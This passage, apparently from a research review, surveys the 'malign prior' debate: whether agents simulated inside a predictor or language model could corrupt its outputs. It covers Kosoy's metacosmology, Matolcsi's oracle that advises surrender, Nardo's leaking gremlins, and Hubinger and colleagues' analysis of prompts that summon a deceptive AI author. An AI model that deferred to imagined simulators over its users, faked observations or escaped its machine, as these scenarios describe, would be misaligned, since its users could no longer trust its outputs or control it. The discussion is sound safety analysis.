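A sceptical commenter on the review found this kind of reasoning alien to people, who usually give concrete and vivid things more weight than abstract ones. No argument about distant simulators would persuade the commenter to stab a family member. Kosoy asked what the commenter would do if highly confident that simulators would send the whole family to heaven after the stabbing and to hell otherwise, and noted that people already let surgeons cut them open for their own good. The commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument. Kosoy replied that this only reflects how little we know about metacosmology, and that someone might feel differently if metacosmology explained the exact values of physical constants and nothing else did.

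The commenter also proposed an AI that stops and asks for help when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that if small conflicts counted, the AI would stop constantly, and if they didn't, the malign hypotheses would win because they are so much more probable for a cartesian AI. The commenter then asked whether Kosoy herself would side with the simulators if she thought about it long enough, suggesting that if she wouldn't, a clever AI might not either. She replied that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning, since simulators have a reason to target the summoned being but hardly any reason to target a milkmaid.

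This last reply seems right within its limited scope, but it shows how much the second property matters. A predictor that gives other people's points of view as much weight as its own would lose much of the basis for treating its own as special. Kosoy gives no argument that trained networks are cartesian in the required sense, or that their preference for simplicity resembles the one in the story.

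Christiano doubted that the problem matters in realistic cases, because a predictor shouldn't be much weaker than the agents it runs. Kosoy also disputed this, objecting that the predictor only infers what the attackers would do and doesn't run them. Christiano agreed that this is better, but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world, because a predictor could instead learn whatever lessons those agents had learned and apply them directly. Kosoy replied that reasoning about simulators might sometimes be justified. If the best explanation of some physical constant were that simulators like universes with that value, a rational AI should take them into account.

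### Making the predictor part of the world

Kosoy's proposed remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel. Its hypotheses describe the world from the outside. The AI searches each described world for places where its own source code is running, and expects to observe whatever inputs the code receives there. The hypotheses no longer need a complicated rule that connects physics to a camera, so the simulators can't gain an advantage by offering a simpler rule. Kosoy conjectures, but hasn't proved, that two such reasoners in the same universe would reach the same beliefs. This would stop an AI from deciding that it is in a simulation while its users see no reason to think so.

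Christiano accepted that the change removes one advantage of malign hypotheses, but not the one they get from focusing only on predictions that matter. He expected their lead to remain too large for safeguards that compare competing hypotheses to work. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could still explain better than the true one, once both only have to account for the laws of physics. Neither gave a calculation. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy also mentions an "atheist prior", which would use knowledge of metacosmology to exclude simulation hypotheses, but she thinks it might be very difficult to build.

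The 2016 post had already described how aliens might attack a predictor whose model of the world includes itself. They could build many predictors like ours, feed them the data we would feed ours, and then add a message they chose. If they guessed our data well, most predictors that had received that data would belong to the aliens, so ours would predict their message next. Zoos make this attack harder to dismiss because their copies of Earth are physical planets.

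One possible defence is to give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, since a natural Earth probably has more influence than any one zoo. But the designers would need to know beforehand which parts of the universe are valuable. If they were wrong, the aliens could give the zoos control of a region that the rule overvalued. The post is pessimistic about this defence and reports that Christiano was too. A commenter suggested that an AI with the right goals would weigh importance correctly without a special rule, but added that an AI which learns its goals by watching a human teacher has to predict the teacher, and aliens could try to distort those predictions too.

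Matolcsi argued in 2024 that the same argument can be made without the universal prior. In his story, humanity must decide whether to fight its alien neighbours or accept their demands, and asks a superintelligent oracle which choice its president would approve of ten years later. The oracle is honest, and war is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so most oracles with its observations are probably in simulations. It guesses that the simulators want to influence real oracles and that their values are closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects the simulators to show approval after a surrender and disapproval after a war, so it tells humanity to surrender.

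The simulators in this version can live in a universe like ours and run many simulations. Matolcsi therefore considers it irrelevant whether agents could arise in very simple programs or control a short output channel, and whether anyone can compute the universal prior. The argument instead depends on assumptions about how many simulations exist and what they are for. Someone could accept that most oracles are simulated and still doubt that most simulators are trying to manipulate real oracles.

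He thinks the oracle goes wrong partly because the simulations that need the least computation contain only the oracle, which gives it a reason to doubt that anyone else exists. But making it agree with humans about the probability of being simulated wouldn't be enough, because simulating the whole Earth would still take few resources compared with what the simulators might gain. If he is right, Kosoy's conjectured agreement between an AI and its users would not solve the problem.

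Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was asking for a probability at all. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for every real one, but the real decision affects a million times as much as any simulated one. The oracle is then 99.9% likely to be in a simulation, yet 99.9% of what its answer affects is in the real world. An adviser who weighed outcomes by their importance would therefore answer as if the situation were real. This approach resembles the defence in the 2016 post and has the same difficulty of deciding what is important. Matolcsi doubts that the argument will matter in practice for some time, and thinks there are more ordinary reasons not to base decisions on an oracle's predictions.

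### Whether the training objective is at fault

Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is whether a system that achieved its training objective perfectly would do what people want, from inner alignment, which is whether the trained system pursues that objective. A malign prior looks like a failure of inner alignment, because people ask for accurate predictions and get agents that only behave like a predictor for a while. But if the best possible score on a prediction objective requires something like the universal prior, and that prior is malign, the objective is also at fault, and training that came closer to the best score would bring the system closer to the danger. If the fault is only in what training happens to find, as in Hubinger's argument about search, better training could remove it.

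Another reviewer of Xu's post argued that malignness depends on the situation as well as the agents. The universal predictor's error bound stops agents inside it from distorting predictions indefinitely. But the bound fails if the world responds to the predictor's outputs, because the predictor is uncomputable, which makes a world that depends on it uncomputable too. The reviewer therefore expected the problem to disappear once researchers find a good way to handle predictors that are part of the world they predict.

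Christiano didn't see why it would, and pointed again to important decisions on which people get no feedback. The reviewer liked this framing, and concluded that people need to be able to tell which answer is right for every kind of question that an agent inside the predictor could recognise. They could then train the system on examples of each kind before relying on it. Christiano added that they must also find those questions in advance. Otherwise, even if they could recognise the right answer in every case, there could be a catastrophe the first time the system is given a question they hadn't thought to include.

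## Writers of 2022 on GPT as a simulator that simulated agents might distort

Most of this debate concerned predictors that nobody had built. But by 2022 people were using GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text, and much of its output portrayed people with plans and goals. *Simulators*, an essay that the AI alignment company Conjecture put online on 2 September 2022, offered a vocabulary for discussing this. Its author was janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the company.

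janus thought that the usual categories of AI fitted GPT badly. An agent pursues a goal, but GPT can portray characters with opposite goals in the same scene. An oracle tries to give true answers, but GPT predicts whatever text is likely to come next, including other people's mistakes. janus therefore proposed "simulator" for any model that learns by predicting its training data, and "simulacrum" for a character or process that the model's predictions portray.

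### A predictor that portrays agents

To generate text with GPT, a program runs the model to get a probability for each possible next token, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. janus compares the model to the laws of physics and the simulacra to things that obey those laws. A failed exam is evidence about what the student knows, not about the laws of physics. In the same way, a wrong answer from one simulacrum doesn't show that GPT can't produce the right one, because a different prompt might produce a more capable simulacrum.

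janus describes the training objective as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". In other words, take all the texts that the source of the training data might produce, keep those that begin with the text so far, and report how often each token comes next. If 1,000 of them begin with "The detective opened the" and 300 continue with "door", the ideal probability for "door" is 30%. Log loss rewards a model for giving exactly these probabilities.

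A model could get closer to this ideal without becoming more like an agent. janus argues in the prediction orthogonality thesis that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor is also better at predicting foolish people and things without goals, such as the weather. The predicted text need not favour the characters in it either. In stories, an ambitious villain's plans often fail because of an oversight, and a good predictor will reproduce that pattern.

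janus also gives a reason to doubt that GPT is an agent that cares about predicting text. Such an agent would want to make its text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being shut down. But GPT generates no text during training. The training software compares each prediction with a next token that is already fixed, so the model can't lower its loss by influencing what comes next.

In a comment on *Simulators*, the researcher Adam Jermyn asked whether training might teach a model to predict one token slightly worse in order to predict the next one better. janus replied that this can happen in a limited sense. The calculations for later tokens can use the results of earlier calculations, so training rewards a model for working some things out early, but not for steering the text towards something more predictable. Jermyn concluded that a model might still generalise in a way that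 produced self-fulfilling prophecies, but that training doesn't specifically select for this, and janus agreed.

All these claims depend on training having produced a model that actually predicts, which janus calls being inner-aligned. The essay leaves open whether powerful models will be inner-aligned.

Oliver Habryka reviewed the essay after GPT-4 came out and thought its central claim was wrong. He doubted that a network predicts text by running some process forward in time. His example is a text that gives a hash, a scrambled code computed from some data, followed by the data itself. The writer had the data first, computed the hash, and then pasted the hash before the data. To predict the data from the hash, a model would have to undo the scrambling, which is practically impossible, and simulating the writer step by step in the order of the text wouldn't help.

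Charlie Steiner, who had compared the two "teams" of programs that summer, replied that the simulation is the growing text, and GPT is the rule that takes it from one state to the next. On this reading, janus makes no claim about how the network calculates each step. Habryka asked what predictions such a loose notion of simulation allows. Rohin Shah answered that one can guess what a model that has only learned to predict text will write by finding the real-world process most likely to have produced the text so far and asking what that process would produce next. Shah admitted that this is literally false but considered it a good first approximation.

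Another commenter, Joe Collman, thought it safer to say that GPT "currently produces simulations" than that it is a simulator. He worried that people would notice some property of simulators in general and conclude that GPT must have it too. An argument that GPT has a flaw because an ideal simulator would have it is open to this criticism.

### No universal prior in the essay

janus never mentions the universal prior in *Simulators*. The "prior of the training distribution" is a probability distribution over texts, and it contains agents because people wrote the texts or appear in them. The universal prior contains agents because short programs can compute worlds in which they evolve. janus does bring up the Game of Life, but only to illustrate the difference between a rule and the patterns that follow it.

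A footnote is the closest janus comes to Christiano's worry. In the main text, janus writes that training gives the model no direct incentive to control its prompt, and adds in the footnote that a simulated character might have a reason to if it knew what was happening. In the later discussion of Habryka's review, Shah mentions that he would put some probability on a disaster from a far more powerful text predictor "for malign-prior reasons", but he doesn't give the argument. Janus's essay gave later writers some useful terms, but nothing in it shows that janus was extending Christiano's argument to GPT.

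In another comment, Steiner described a more ordinary way for simulated agents to cause harm. He thought that simulating a person writing a diary is safe, but that simulating a reasoner who quickly finds a cure for Alzheimer's disease is not safe by default. No human can do this, so the simulated reasoner must be searching for solutions in some inhuman way, and it might find unexpected and dangerous ones. The danger arises because people ask for the reasoner's answer and act on it. The reasoner doesn't need to know that it is in a simulation or have any weight in a universal prior.

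### Alice, the box and the gremlins

Cleo Nardo's *Prosaic misalignment from the Solomonoff Predictor*, which LessWrong dates to 9 December 2022, made an explicit connection to Christiano's argument. "Prosaic" here refers to AI built with roughly the methods people already use. Nardo had at first assumed the argument had little to do with such systems, but now asked whether the problem could arise within ten years in software running on ordinary AI chips.

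In Nardo's story, Alice finds a mysterious box with a big red button and suspects that it makes ice cream. She gives a universal predictor every fact she has observed and asks whether the box is an ice-cream maker. She will press the button if the probability is high. The box would actually release gremlins, Nardo's name for the consequentialists in Christiano's argument.

Some of the programs the predictor considers simulate a universe that contains gremlins and a parallel version of Alice. These gremlins want the real Alice to let gremlins into our universe, and they know that she is consulting her predictor and that a high probability will lead her to do so. So they send the parallel Alice a box that really does make ice cream. The answer to the question is then "yes" in their universe, which slightly raises the probability the real Alice sees.

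Nardo lists four reasons to think that this has no practical importance:

- The gremlins in one program can change the probability only by a tiny amount.
- Nobody can build a universal predictor, because it would need infinite computing power.
- The gremlins influence our universe from a universe that may not exist, and Nardo is suspicious of arguments of this kind.
- The problem may not carry over to approximations. Human reasoning is an approximation of the universal predictor, and people don't seem to have this problem.

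The first reason is weaker than it looks. A 300-bit program has a weight of only 2^-300, but once Alice has entered her facts, the predictor considers only programs that match them. If those programs have a combined weight of 2^-299, the 300-bit program supplies half of the probability. Christiano gave reasons to expect the agents' share, measured this way, to be large. Nardo leaves those reasons out, so the gremlins in the story have much less influence than Christiano's civilizations.

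### Three levels of leak

Nardo then describes a second predictor, which is also impossible to run in practice. It simulates every possible world and counts the worlds in which all of Alice's facts are true (a) and, among those, the worlds in which the box is an ice-cream maker (b). It returns b/a as the probability. Nardo calls this a Monte Carlo predictor, although that name usually refers to methods that take a random sample instead of checking every case. Each world counts once, however long its description is, so simple worlds get no extra weight.

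In a level-1 leak, gremlins change the result without leaving their own simulated world. They can do this by influencing whether Alice's facts are true there or whether the box is harmless. Suppose 1,000 worlds match the facts and the box is harmless in 600 of them. The table shows what happens if gremlins alter 50 worlds.

| What the gremlins do in 50 worlds | Matching worlds (a) | Harmless box (b) | Result (b/a) |
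|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% |
| Replace a harmful box with a harmless one | 1,000 | 650 | 65.0% |
| Make a world match the facts for the first time, and put a harmless box in it | 1,050 | 650 | 61.9% |
| Make a world with a harmful box stop matching the facts | 950 | 600 | 63.2% |

These changes would affect Alice's decision only if she were already close to pressing the button. To raise the result to 99%, the gremlins would have to replace the box in 390 of the 400 worlds where it is harmful, or add 39,000 worlds with harmless boxes. A level-1 leak is therefore dangerous only if gremlins control a large share of the worlds that match the facts.

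In a level-2 leak, gremlins get out of their simulation and into the software that runs it. This could happen if the machine has poor barriers between simulations. The gremlins could then set the output to 0.99 regardless of the counts. A single world could be enough if its gremlins found a flaw in the software.

In a level-3 leak, the gremlins leave the machine. If Alice is easily tempted by ice cream, a level-1 leak may be enough, because she will press the button and release them. If the machine has an internet connection, gremlins who have taken over its software might escape through it. Nardo's last example is a machine that simulates a world by building physical objects from it and poking them to see what they do. Nardo notes that human scientists estimate the probabilities of events in much the same way.

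### Predicting what a leaky machine would report

By late 2022 people were already worried that a language model might simulate an agent, and that the agent might influence or harm the model's users. Nardo describes two precautions, which are to keep the model from simulating agents in much detail and to make sure that crudely simulated agents can't affect anything outside the simulation. These might not be enough if the model has learned to simulate another simulator that fails to contain its own agents.

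Suppose Alice asks GPT-6, at that time a hypothetical future model, whether the box makes ice cream. Nardo gives three questions that the model might in effect be answering:

1. In how many worlds has someone sent Alice an ice-cream maker?
2. For how many worlds would a machine that simulated the world conclude that someone had sent her one?
3. If a machine simulated all the worlds and counted them, what total would it report?

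The table gives Nardo's conclusions about how the model itself would leak in each case.

| Question the model answers | If the imagined machine has a level-1 leak | If it has a level-2 or level-3 leak |
|---|---|---|
| What is true in each world | No leak | No leak |
| What a machine would conclude about each world | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| What a machine would report about all of them | Level 1 | Level 2 |

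The second and third questions differ in how far one escape can spread. Suppose that 50 of the 400 worlds with a harmful box contain gremlins who can take over the machine. If the model considers a separate machine for each world, the gremlins change 50 verdicts and raise the result from 60% to 65%. If the model considers one machine that runs everything, the gremlins from any one of those 50 worlds can set the final output to 99%.

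In either case, the model only estimates what an imaginary machine would report, without running any gremlins or simulating an enormous number of universes. Nardo says the model could do this by reading Christiano's post and reasoning about it as Nardo does. Kosoy had already argued that a predictor can go wrong by reasoning about simulators it doesn't run, and Matolcsi later argued the same about an oracle. This answers the objection that nobody can build a universal predictor, because an imaginary one is enough.

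The distinction between the first two questions has a problem. In a level-1 leak, the gremlins actually send the parallel Alice an ice-cream maker, so a perfect count of worlds where she has one would include the worlds they altered, and the first question would have the same inflated answer as the second. The first question is safe only if the model gives little weight to worlds with gremlins in them. The difference Nardo needs is clear only at level 2, where the machine can report something false about the worlds it has simulated.

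### Whether training would produce this

The argument also needs a reason why a model would learn to answer the second or third question instead of the first. Nardo says "simulator" and "simulator of a simulator" are likely to be equally valid generalisations from a language model's training. The post doesn't support this with an experiment, an example from an existing model or an argument about inductive bias. It also led to little discussion, with only three comments listed on LessWrong.

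The training process suggests that the two generalisations are not equally likely. Suppose the answer to yes-or-no questions in the training text is "yes" 60% of the time. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 65% has an average loss about 0.008 bits higher per question than a model that gives it 60%, or about 7,800 bits over a million questions. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 99%, the extra loss is about 1.7 bits per question. Training therefore works against the leaky generalisation wherever it makes the predictions worse.

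The leaky generalisation could survive training if it gave the same predictions as the direct one on nearly all the training text and different ones later. janus allows for something like this in *Simulators*, noting that many sets of "laws of physics" might fit the training data equally well but disagree about other cases. The outcome would then depend on the model's inductive bias, which probably favours direct prediction. The leaky generalisation requires a model to work out what is true in a world and then what a machine would conclude about that world. The second step takes extra parameters and computation without improving the predictions. Christiano had a similar reason for suspecting that the smallest circuit for a prediction task is free of malign agents.

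Nardo's fourth doubt also applies here. Many people have read Christiano's post, and they don't answer questions about mysterious boxes by guessing what a machine would report if simulated agents were tampering with its output. Nardo doesn't explain why a language model that understood the post would behave differently. The result also depends on details that the model has to make up. An imaginary machine with perfect barriers between its simulations would have no level-2 leak, and Alice doesn't say how good the barriers are.

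The argument is more convincing for certain prompts. Suppose the text so far looks like the printout of a machine that has just simulated every possible world. The best prediction of the next token is whatever that machine would print, so a model that predicts well should answer the third question. If it has learned from its training text that such machines are easy to take over, it may well predict a corrupted result. Here the leak comes from the prompt and requires no unusual generalisation. Alice could avoid it by asking her question another way, unless the model inferred such a source without her suggesting it, as in the later worry that a model might infer an AI author behind an unusual text.

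### Christiano's steps and Nardo's

Nardo's post contains two arguments, one about the universal predictor and one about GPT. The table compares both with the six steps of Christiano's.

| Christiano's step | Nardo on the universal predictor | Nardo on GPT |
|---|---|---|
| A direct description of the data is long | Dropped | Dropped |
| Short programs produce agents | Partly kept: some programs contain gremlins, but Nardo doesn't estimate their length | Replaced: the model considers a machine that might simulate gremlins |
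| The agents find a simple way to send bits out | Replaced: the predictor checks what is true in their world | Replaced: they change what is true in their world or break into the imagined machine |
| They find an important decision and reproduce its data | Kept: they know about Alice, and their world contains a copy of her | Replaced: the model works out what they would do |
| Their program gains weight by predicting well | Dropped | Replaced: the model has learned to predict a leaky machine |
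| They distort a prediction that matters | Kept | Kept, but only as part of the model's estimate |

The fifth row shows the most important change. Nardo's version for GPT has no competition between programs, so estimates of program length aren't evidence for or against it. It depends on a claim about what a model learns in training. People can test that claim on real networks, but they can't run tests on the universal prior.

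The gremlins also have a weaker motive than Christiano's agents. In Nardo's version for GPT, no program containing gremlins needs to run anywhere, and the gremlins gain nothing from their plan unless some model predicts that they would carry it out. The argument therefore relies more on decision theory, as in Christiano's case of an AI that only reasons about the prior in the abstract.

The two arguments also differ in how easily people could discover the problem. Christiano's agents have to predict correctly until the decision they care about, or they lose their weight. This constraint would not apply to a model that had learned to predict a leaky machine, so it might give inflated answers from the first time someone asked a question that gremlins would care about. Researchers could test for this by asking such questions when they know the answers. The stakes would have to look real to the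 model, however, because gremlins would have no reason to interfere with a question that affects nothing.

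## Unlikely prompts and the prediction of a malign AI's text

Nardo's gremlins belong to hypothetical universes. A malign AI could also exist in our own world, and a language model that assigns this some probability might sometimes predict what such an AI would write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine this danger at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They hoped that people could get AI safety research from a powerful language model by having it predict what human researchers would write under favourable conditions. But a prompt for unusually good research describes an unlikely document, and the most likely explanation for such a document may not be that honest humans wrote it.

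### Textbooks from other histories

Several posts worked on this plan in 2022. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, published that July, credits janus with the strategy. It treats a language model as a prior over worlds, from which people select the worlds that meet some condition.

*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) includes some ambitious prompts of this kind. One describes a history in which humanity bans machine-learning research in the year 2000 and spends 2% of its GDP on AI alignment. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to build a safe superhuman AI, and others spend another century checking it. The prompt stops where the textbook's first page would start, so the model has to predict the textbook's text.

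Another prompt introduces a researcher called Alice (not the Alice who owns Nardo's box), who says she is the best in the world at alignment and wants to help. Jermyn points out that Alice could be a helpful expert, an overconfident human, or a deceptive AI that is playing along. To exclude the overconfident human, who is fairly harmless, the prompt can add that Alice has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. But this doesn't exclude the dangerous possibility, a deceptive AI, because it might have taken over the world and arranged those confirmations.

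Jermyn's answer was to set a trap with a prompt describing a world where an unaligned AI would gain by harming people openly. A deceptive Alice should then reveal herself. Jermyn conceded that this wouldn't catch an Alice who had committed to acting only very subtly, such as by nudging human culture over a million years.

In the comments, one reader was nervous about such unlikely histories "because the solomonoff prior is malign". The reader suspected that if a prompt described a world that studies alignment but never runs simulations, the most likely explanation would be a deceptive AI that had already taken over and was staging strange events so that people in our world would simulate it. Someone replied that a language model's prior comes from its training data, which gives it no reason to prefer short descriptions. That seems right, but the worry applies to any predictor that weighs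 possible causes by their probability, once the ordinary cause becomes improbable enough.

### The camera and the prompt

Hubinger and colleagues take their account of prediction from a 2021 report by Christiano, Xu and Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the correct prediction is an image of a diamond. The predictor may have inferred that the diamond is gone, but its output doesn't show this.

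A language model's "camera" is the process that turns events into training text. People write about some events, some of that writing reaches the internet, and software collects, filters and tokenises it. On this view, a model needs some representation of both the world and this process to predict the text well.

A prompt is then a reading from the camera. The model infers which states of the world would probably have produced it and predicts what the camera would show next. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt in which Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family, but one with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake and would continue the text very differently.

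People can tell the model only that a document claiming a solution to alignment has appeared, not that researchers have found one, so every possible cause of the document remains a candidate. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of conditioning an observation conditional.

The most likely source of exceptional work also changes over time. An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 probably came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves, excellent work of other kinds also becomes evidence of an AI author, and the growing amount of AI text online raises the probability that any given text was written by an AI. Even GPT-3.5 ended one article about AI by saying that an AI had written it.

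### Where the malign explanation takes over

Suppose that, before the prompt, the model gives a probability b to there already being a malign AI that could fake any observation and would fake this one. Let h be the probability that no such AI exists and the observation comes about honestly. The AI produces the observation with certainty, so the two routes to the prompt have probabilities b and h. If there are no other routes, Bayes' rule gives the malign AI's share of the explanation as

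b / (b + h)

The table uses b = 10^-4. All the figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity in a real model.

| Probability of the honest route (h) | Malign share |
|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 1% |
| 10^-4 | 50% |
| 10^-6 | 99% |

Making the prompt more impressive lowers h but doesn't change b. Once h falls below b, a malign AI is more likely to be the author, so Hubinger and colleagues treat b as the lowest probability a prompt can safely have. This limit is lenient, since a prompt at the limit has an even chance of producing malign text. To keep that chance down to 1%, h has to be about a hundred times b.

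An earlier version appears in Lucassen and Hubinger (2022), *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. If an observation has probability x in a world without a manipulative AI, then seeing it multiplies the odds of such an AI by 1/x. They used this to decide whether people should carry out a plan themselves or ask a model to predict a world in which it had worked. Let c be the plan's chance of success, and n the model's probability that no manipulative AI exists. The chance that the predicted world is an honest one is

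nc / (nc + 1 − n)

For a plan with a 50% chance of success, this comes to 82% if n is 90%, so asking the model is better than trying the plan. If n is 50%, it comes to only 33%. The comparison assumes that our world contains no manipulative AI. The danger exists even then, because it comes from the model's uncertainty.

Both versions rely heavily on the AI faking the right observation. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that it might do so because it suspects it is inside a simulation, or because it wants influence in worlds where it doesn't exist. An AI that controls a galaxy could use a small fraction of its resources to stage a thousand years of false alignment research, in the hope that people elsewhere will predict its world and copy the results.

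A commenter on their post pointed out that the AI would also have to guess which observation people would choose. If it produces that observation with probability p, the malign share becomes pb / (pb + h). If p is one in a thousand, the 99% in the last row of the table falls to 9%. The commenter proposed lowering p by choosing at random among many prompts that would work equally well.

A reply showed that this gains less than it seems to. Suppose four events would each help, no two can happen together, and each has a one-in-eight chance of really happening. If people pick one at random, a malign AI has a one-in-four chance of having faked that one, so the prompt doubles the odds of a malign AI. But a prompt in which one of the four happened, without specifying which, has a one-in-two chance of really happening and also doubles the odds, so people might as well use that vaguer prompt.

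Still, the AI can't be certain to satisfy every prompt, because many prompts contradict each other and it has to choose among them. Christiano's argument includes a penalty in bits for a similar choice by its agents, but the simple formula leaves that penalty out. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no AI would always know exactly what people will condition on, and that this lowers the risk.

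The formula also leaves out other harmless explanations. A document titled as a full solution to alignment might be a joke, fiction, or a prompt for a language model. If these have a combined probability of 10^-3, the malign share in the table's last row is only 9%, and the model will mostly produce something useless. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence that the document is real, such as reliable news reports or signed testimonials from researchers. If a malign AI could fake the testimonials too, that evidence would push the share back up towards 99%, so the useless answers that users would want to get rid of give some protection.

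### Why a weaker model could write dangerous text

A model that is far from superintelligent can't work out exactly what a superintelligence would write, but Hubinger and colleagues think its best guess could still be dangerous. They compare the model to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to act as a malign superintelligence would. The researcher has only human abilities, but nobody should trust their advice. Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival.

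Hubinger and colleagues expect models to predict malign superintelligences before anyone has built one. To do this, a model needs only to represent the possibility that such AIs exist and might do dangerous things, as people already can, without having seen examples of their writing. It should give some probability to a malign superintelligence having contributed to its data, and a prompt for text that humans are unlikely to produce raises that probability.

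This assumes much less about training than Nardo's argument does, because working out who probably wrote something, and why, helps a model predict almost any text.

However, the comparison with a human impostor suggests a limit on the harm to expect. The text can only be as cunning as the model that writes it, so a careful reader might find the flaw in a fake proof by a human-level system. For planning purposes, Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading a prediction of a malign superintelligence is always fatal. This assumption is cautious, and their argument about weaker models doesn't show that it's true.

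The argument also applies only if the system people use is still a predictor. Developers usually train a language model further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the trained model still behaves like the original predictor given a particular condition. If it does, rewarding helpfulness might select the condition "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" would get the same reward. If the trained model is another kind of system, such as an agent with its own goals, careful prompting gives no assurance that it is safe.

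### Remedies that change the prompt or the data

Most of the proposed remedies try to keep h well above b.

Asking a model for alignment research from next year, instead of from 2050, leaves less time for somebody to build a malign AI in the predicted world, but it also leaves humans less time to do the research. Humans may be so unlikely to fully solve alignment within a year that the shorter horizon raises the probability that a malign AI wrote the predicted solution.

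People could instead divide the problem into many small parts and ask for each separately, so that no single prompt is very unlikely. They can't then feed the answers back in and ask for another year of work, because a year's research that appears overnight is even less likely than research that takes a year. The risks of separate requests can also add up. If each has an independent 1% chance of producing malign text, a hundred requests have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. The total risk is smaller if the model already assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to malign AIs existing, since the requests will then tend to be all safe or all unsafe.

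The prompt could describe a world with less AI by including an event that holds back AI development, such as a solar flare, the destruction of chip factories or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. The event's usefulness depends on the probability the model assigns to it.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 10^-4 to a malign AI existing today and 5% to one appearing within ten years. Human researchers have a 1% chance of solving the problem themselves in that time, and either AI would fake a solution. The disaster prevents anyone from building a new AI but doesn't change the researchers' chances, and only an AI that already exists could fake reports of the disaster.

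| Disaster in the prompt | Honest route | Malign route | Malign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5.01% | 83% |
| One with a 10% chance | 0.1% | 0.01% | 9% |
| One with a 1% chance | 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% |
| One with a 0.1% chance | 0.001% | 0.01% | 91% |

Describing a disaster in the prompt helps a great deal if the model assigns it a fairly high probability, but is worse than describing none if the model assigns it a very low one. People may misjudge these probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues consider nuclear war "not that unlikely", but a model that is better at predicting international politics might assign it a lower probability.

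Developers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it only about the period up to the present. This lowers b, because a malign AI was less likely to exist then. If b falls to 10^-8, the malign share for a prompt with h at 10^-6 drops from about 99% to about 1%. This seems to be the most effective remedy against an AI that already exists, but the model would probably be less useful without recent data or questions about the future.

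Training on everything and then asking about an altered past would avoid that loss. However, a model trained on data about the real 2020 may treat a prompt in which a nuclear war began that year as fiction or as evidence that the records were tampered with. Even a model trained only on old data has one piece of later information, that somebody built it, so it might predict only histories that lead to its own creation.

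**Asking for less.** The safest request is for work that humans would probably produce anyway. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of prompts that ask for better and better work, measuring the quality of the answers, and stopping when it no longer improves. Asking for more than the model can do adds risk and gains nothing. This advice is sensible and easy to follow whatever the values of b and h, but it doesn't make ambitious requests safe. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can match the best work that any group of humans could do. Beyond that, h is practically zero, so only an AI could be the author.

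They also consider removing all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model never learns to predict an AI author. A few missed documents might make this fail, and a malign AI could persuade humans to write what it wanted. The prompt could instead describe a world where developers build AI by safer methods, so that any AI author would more likely be benign. Writing such a prompt requires some idea of which methods are safer.

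Hubinger and colleagues also raise an objection to these remedies, which is that predicting the future is safe only if malign AIs are unlikely, in which case people need the help less. They reply that a prompt can describe a world more careful than ours, where people only have to write down a solution. We could use that solution even if a war had left them unable to.

### Whether the camera is a physical thing

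The remedies assume that the model places its camera somewhere in our world. Lucassen and Hubinger made this assumption openly in 2022. They assumed that their model couldn't consider that aliens might be simulating the whole world, "to avoid concerns from simulated consequentialists". The phrase recalls Christiano's argument about agents in other universes, which they set aside without trying to answer.

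*Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses this problem under the name anthropic capture. A model might assign substantial probability to its training data coming from a simulation, and then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change it. A future malign AI could encourage this by running many simulations of the model to influence its predictions. Unlikely prompts make the problem worse, because a coincidence such as a lucky result from a random number generator is easier to arrange in a simulation.

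Hubinger and colleagues say the outcome depends on how the model represents its camera. If it has learned a specific physical process, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", it would have no reason to predict what a simulated camera shows, even if it knew simulations existed, because that would be a different camera. Alternatively, the model might weigh every process that could have generated its data against the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a general inductor, and it would treat a simulated camera as another hypothesis.

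Their example of this second approach is Solomonoff induction, for which they cite a 2012 introduction by Alex Altair. Their reference list contains neither Christiano's 2016 post nor Xu's, and they don't compare the lengths of programs that contain civilizations. Their simulators are future AIs, which could exist in our own universe. The danger is still close to the one Kosoy described for cartesian predictors, and the physical camera has much the same purpose as her remedy.

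Careful prompts do little against anthropic capture, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. The probability the model assigns to being in a simulation sets another floor, which using old data doesn't lower. Suppose that probability is 10^-3 and the simulators would produce whatever the prompt describes. Old data might reduce b to 10^-8, but a prompt with h at 10^-6 would still lead to a simulator's text 99.9% of the time. The only remedy is to use more likely prompts, which are less useful.

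A model might never learn to represent the possibility that it is in a simulation, since this doesn't improve its predictions of the training text. Hubinger and colleagues mention this hope, but point out that a model which had learned a very general method of searching for explanations would find the simulation hypothesis anyway. Alternatively, a model could consider the hypothesis but refuse on principle to be manipulated. They think it would be difficult to train a pure predictor to do this, and that it would probably require something more like an agent, which they were trying to avoid.

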